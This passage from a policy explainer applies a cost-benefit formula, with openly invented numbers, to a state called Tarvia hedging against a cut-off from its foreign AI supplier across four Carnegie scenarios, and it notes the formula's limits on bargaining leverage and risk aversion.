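Carnegie's scenarios change both the loss (*L*) and the quality of the fallback (*q*). Their values below are again invented, and the other numbers are the same as at the start.

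| Scenario | Loss without a fallback (*L*) | Share avoided (*q*) | Gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | 20 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Transform or Die | 60 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Tiered Access | 40 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Chokepoint World | 100 | 0.2 | −4.0 |

An expensive hedge is worth its cost only in Transform or Die, where a cut-off would be very damaging and a good substitute exists. In Adopt for Advantage, the fallback works even better but prevents a smaller loss, so Tarvia should choose a cheaper one. Stored models and a common interface, at $5 million a year, would produce a net gain of 1.2 if they worked as well as the expensive hedge. In Chokepoint World, the expensive hedge would break even only if the chance of a cut-off were already 30%.

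The formula leaves out how a fallback affects bargaining. If a cut-off would cost Tarvia 60, its supplier can demand concessions worth almost that much. A fallback that avoids 70% of the damage lowers the limit to 18, even if no cut-off ever happens. Stanford FSI adds that domestic capacity may deter a cut-off, which would offset some of the risk from annoying the supplier. The formula also considers only average losses, and a government that could not survive a loss of 60 might reasonably pay more than the average justifies.

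Tarvia can only guess at *p* and *d*, which depend on decisions in Washington. It can estimate *q* much better by switching off its main supplier for a day and recording which services stop.
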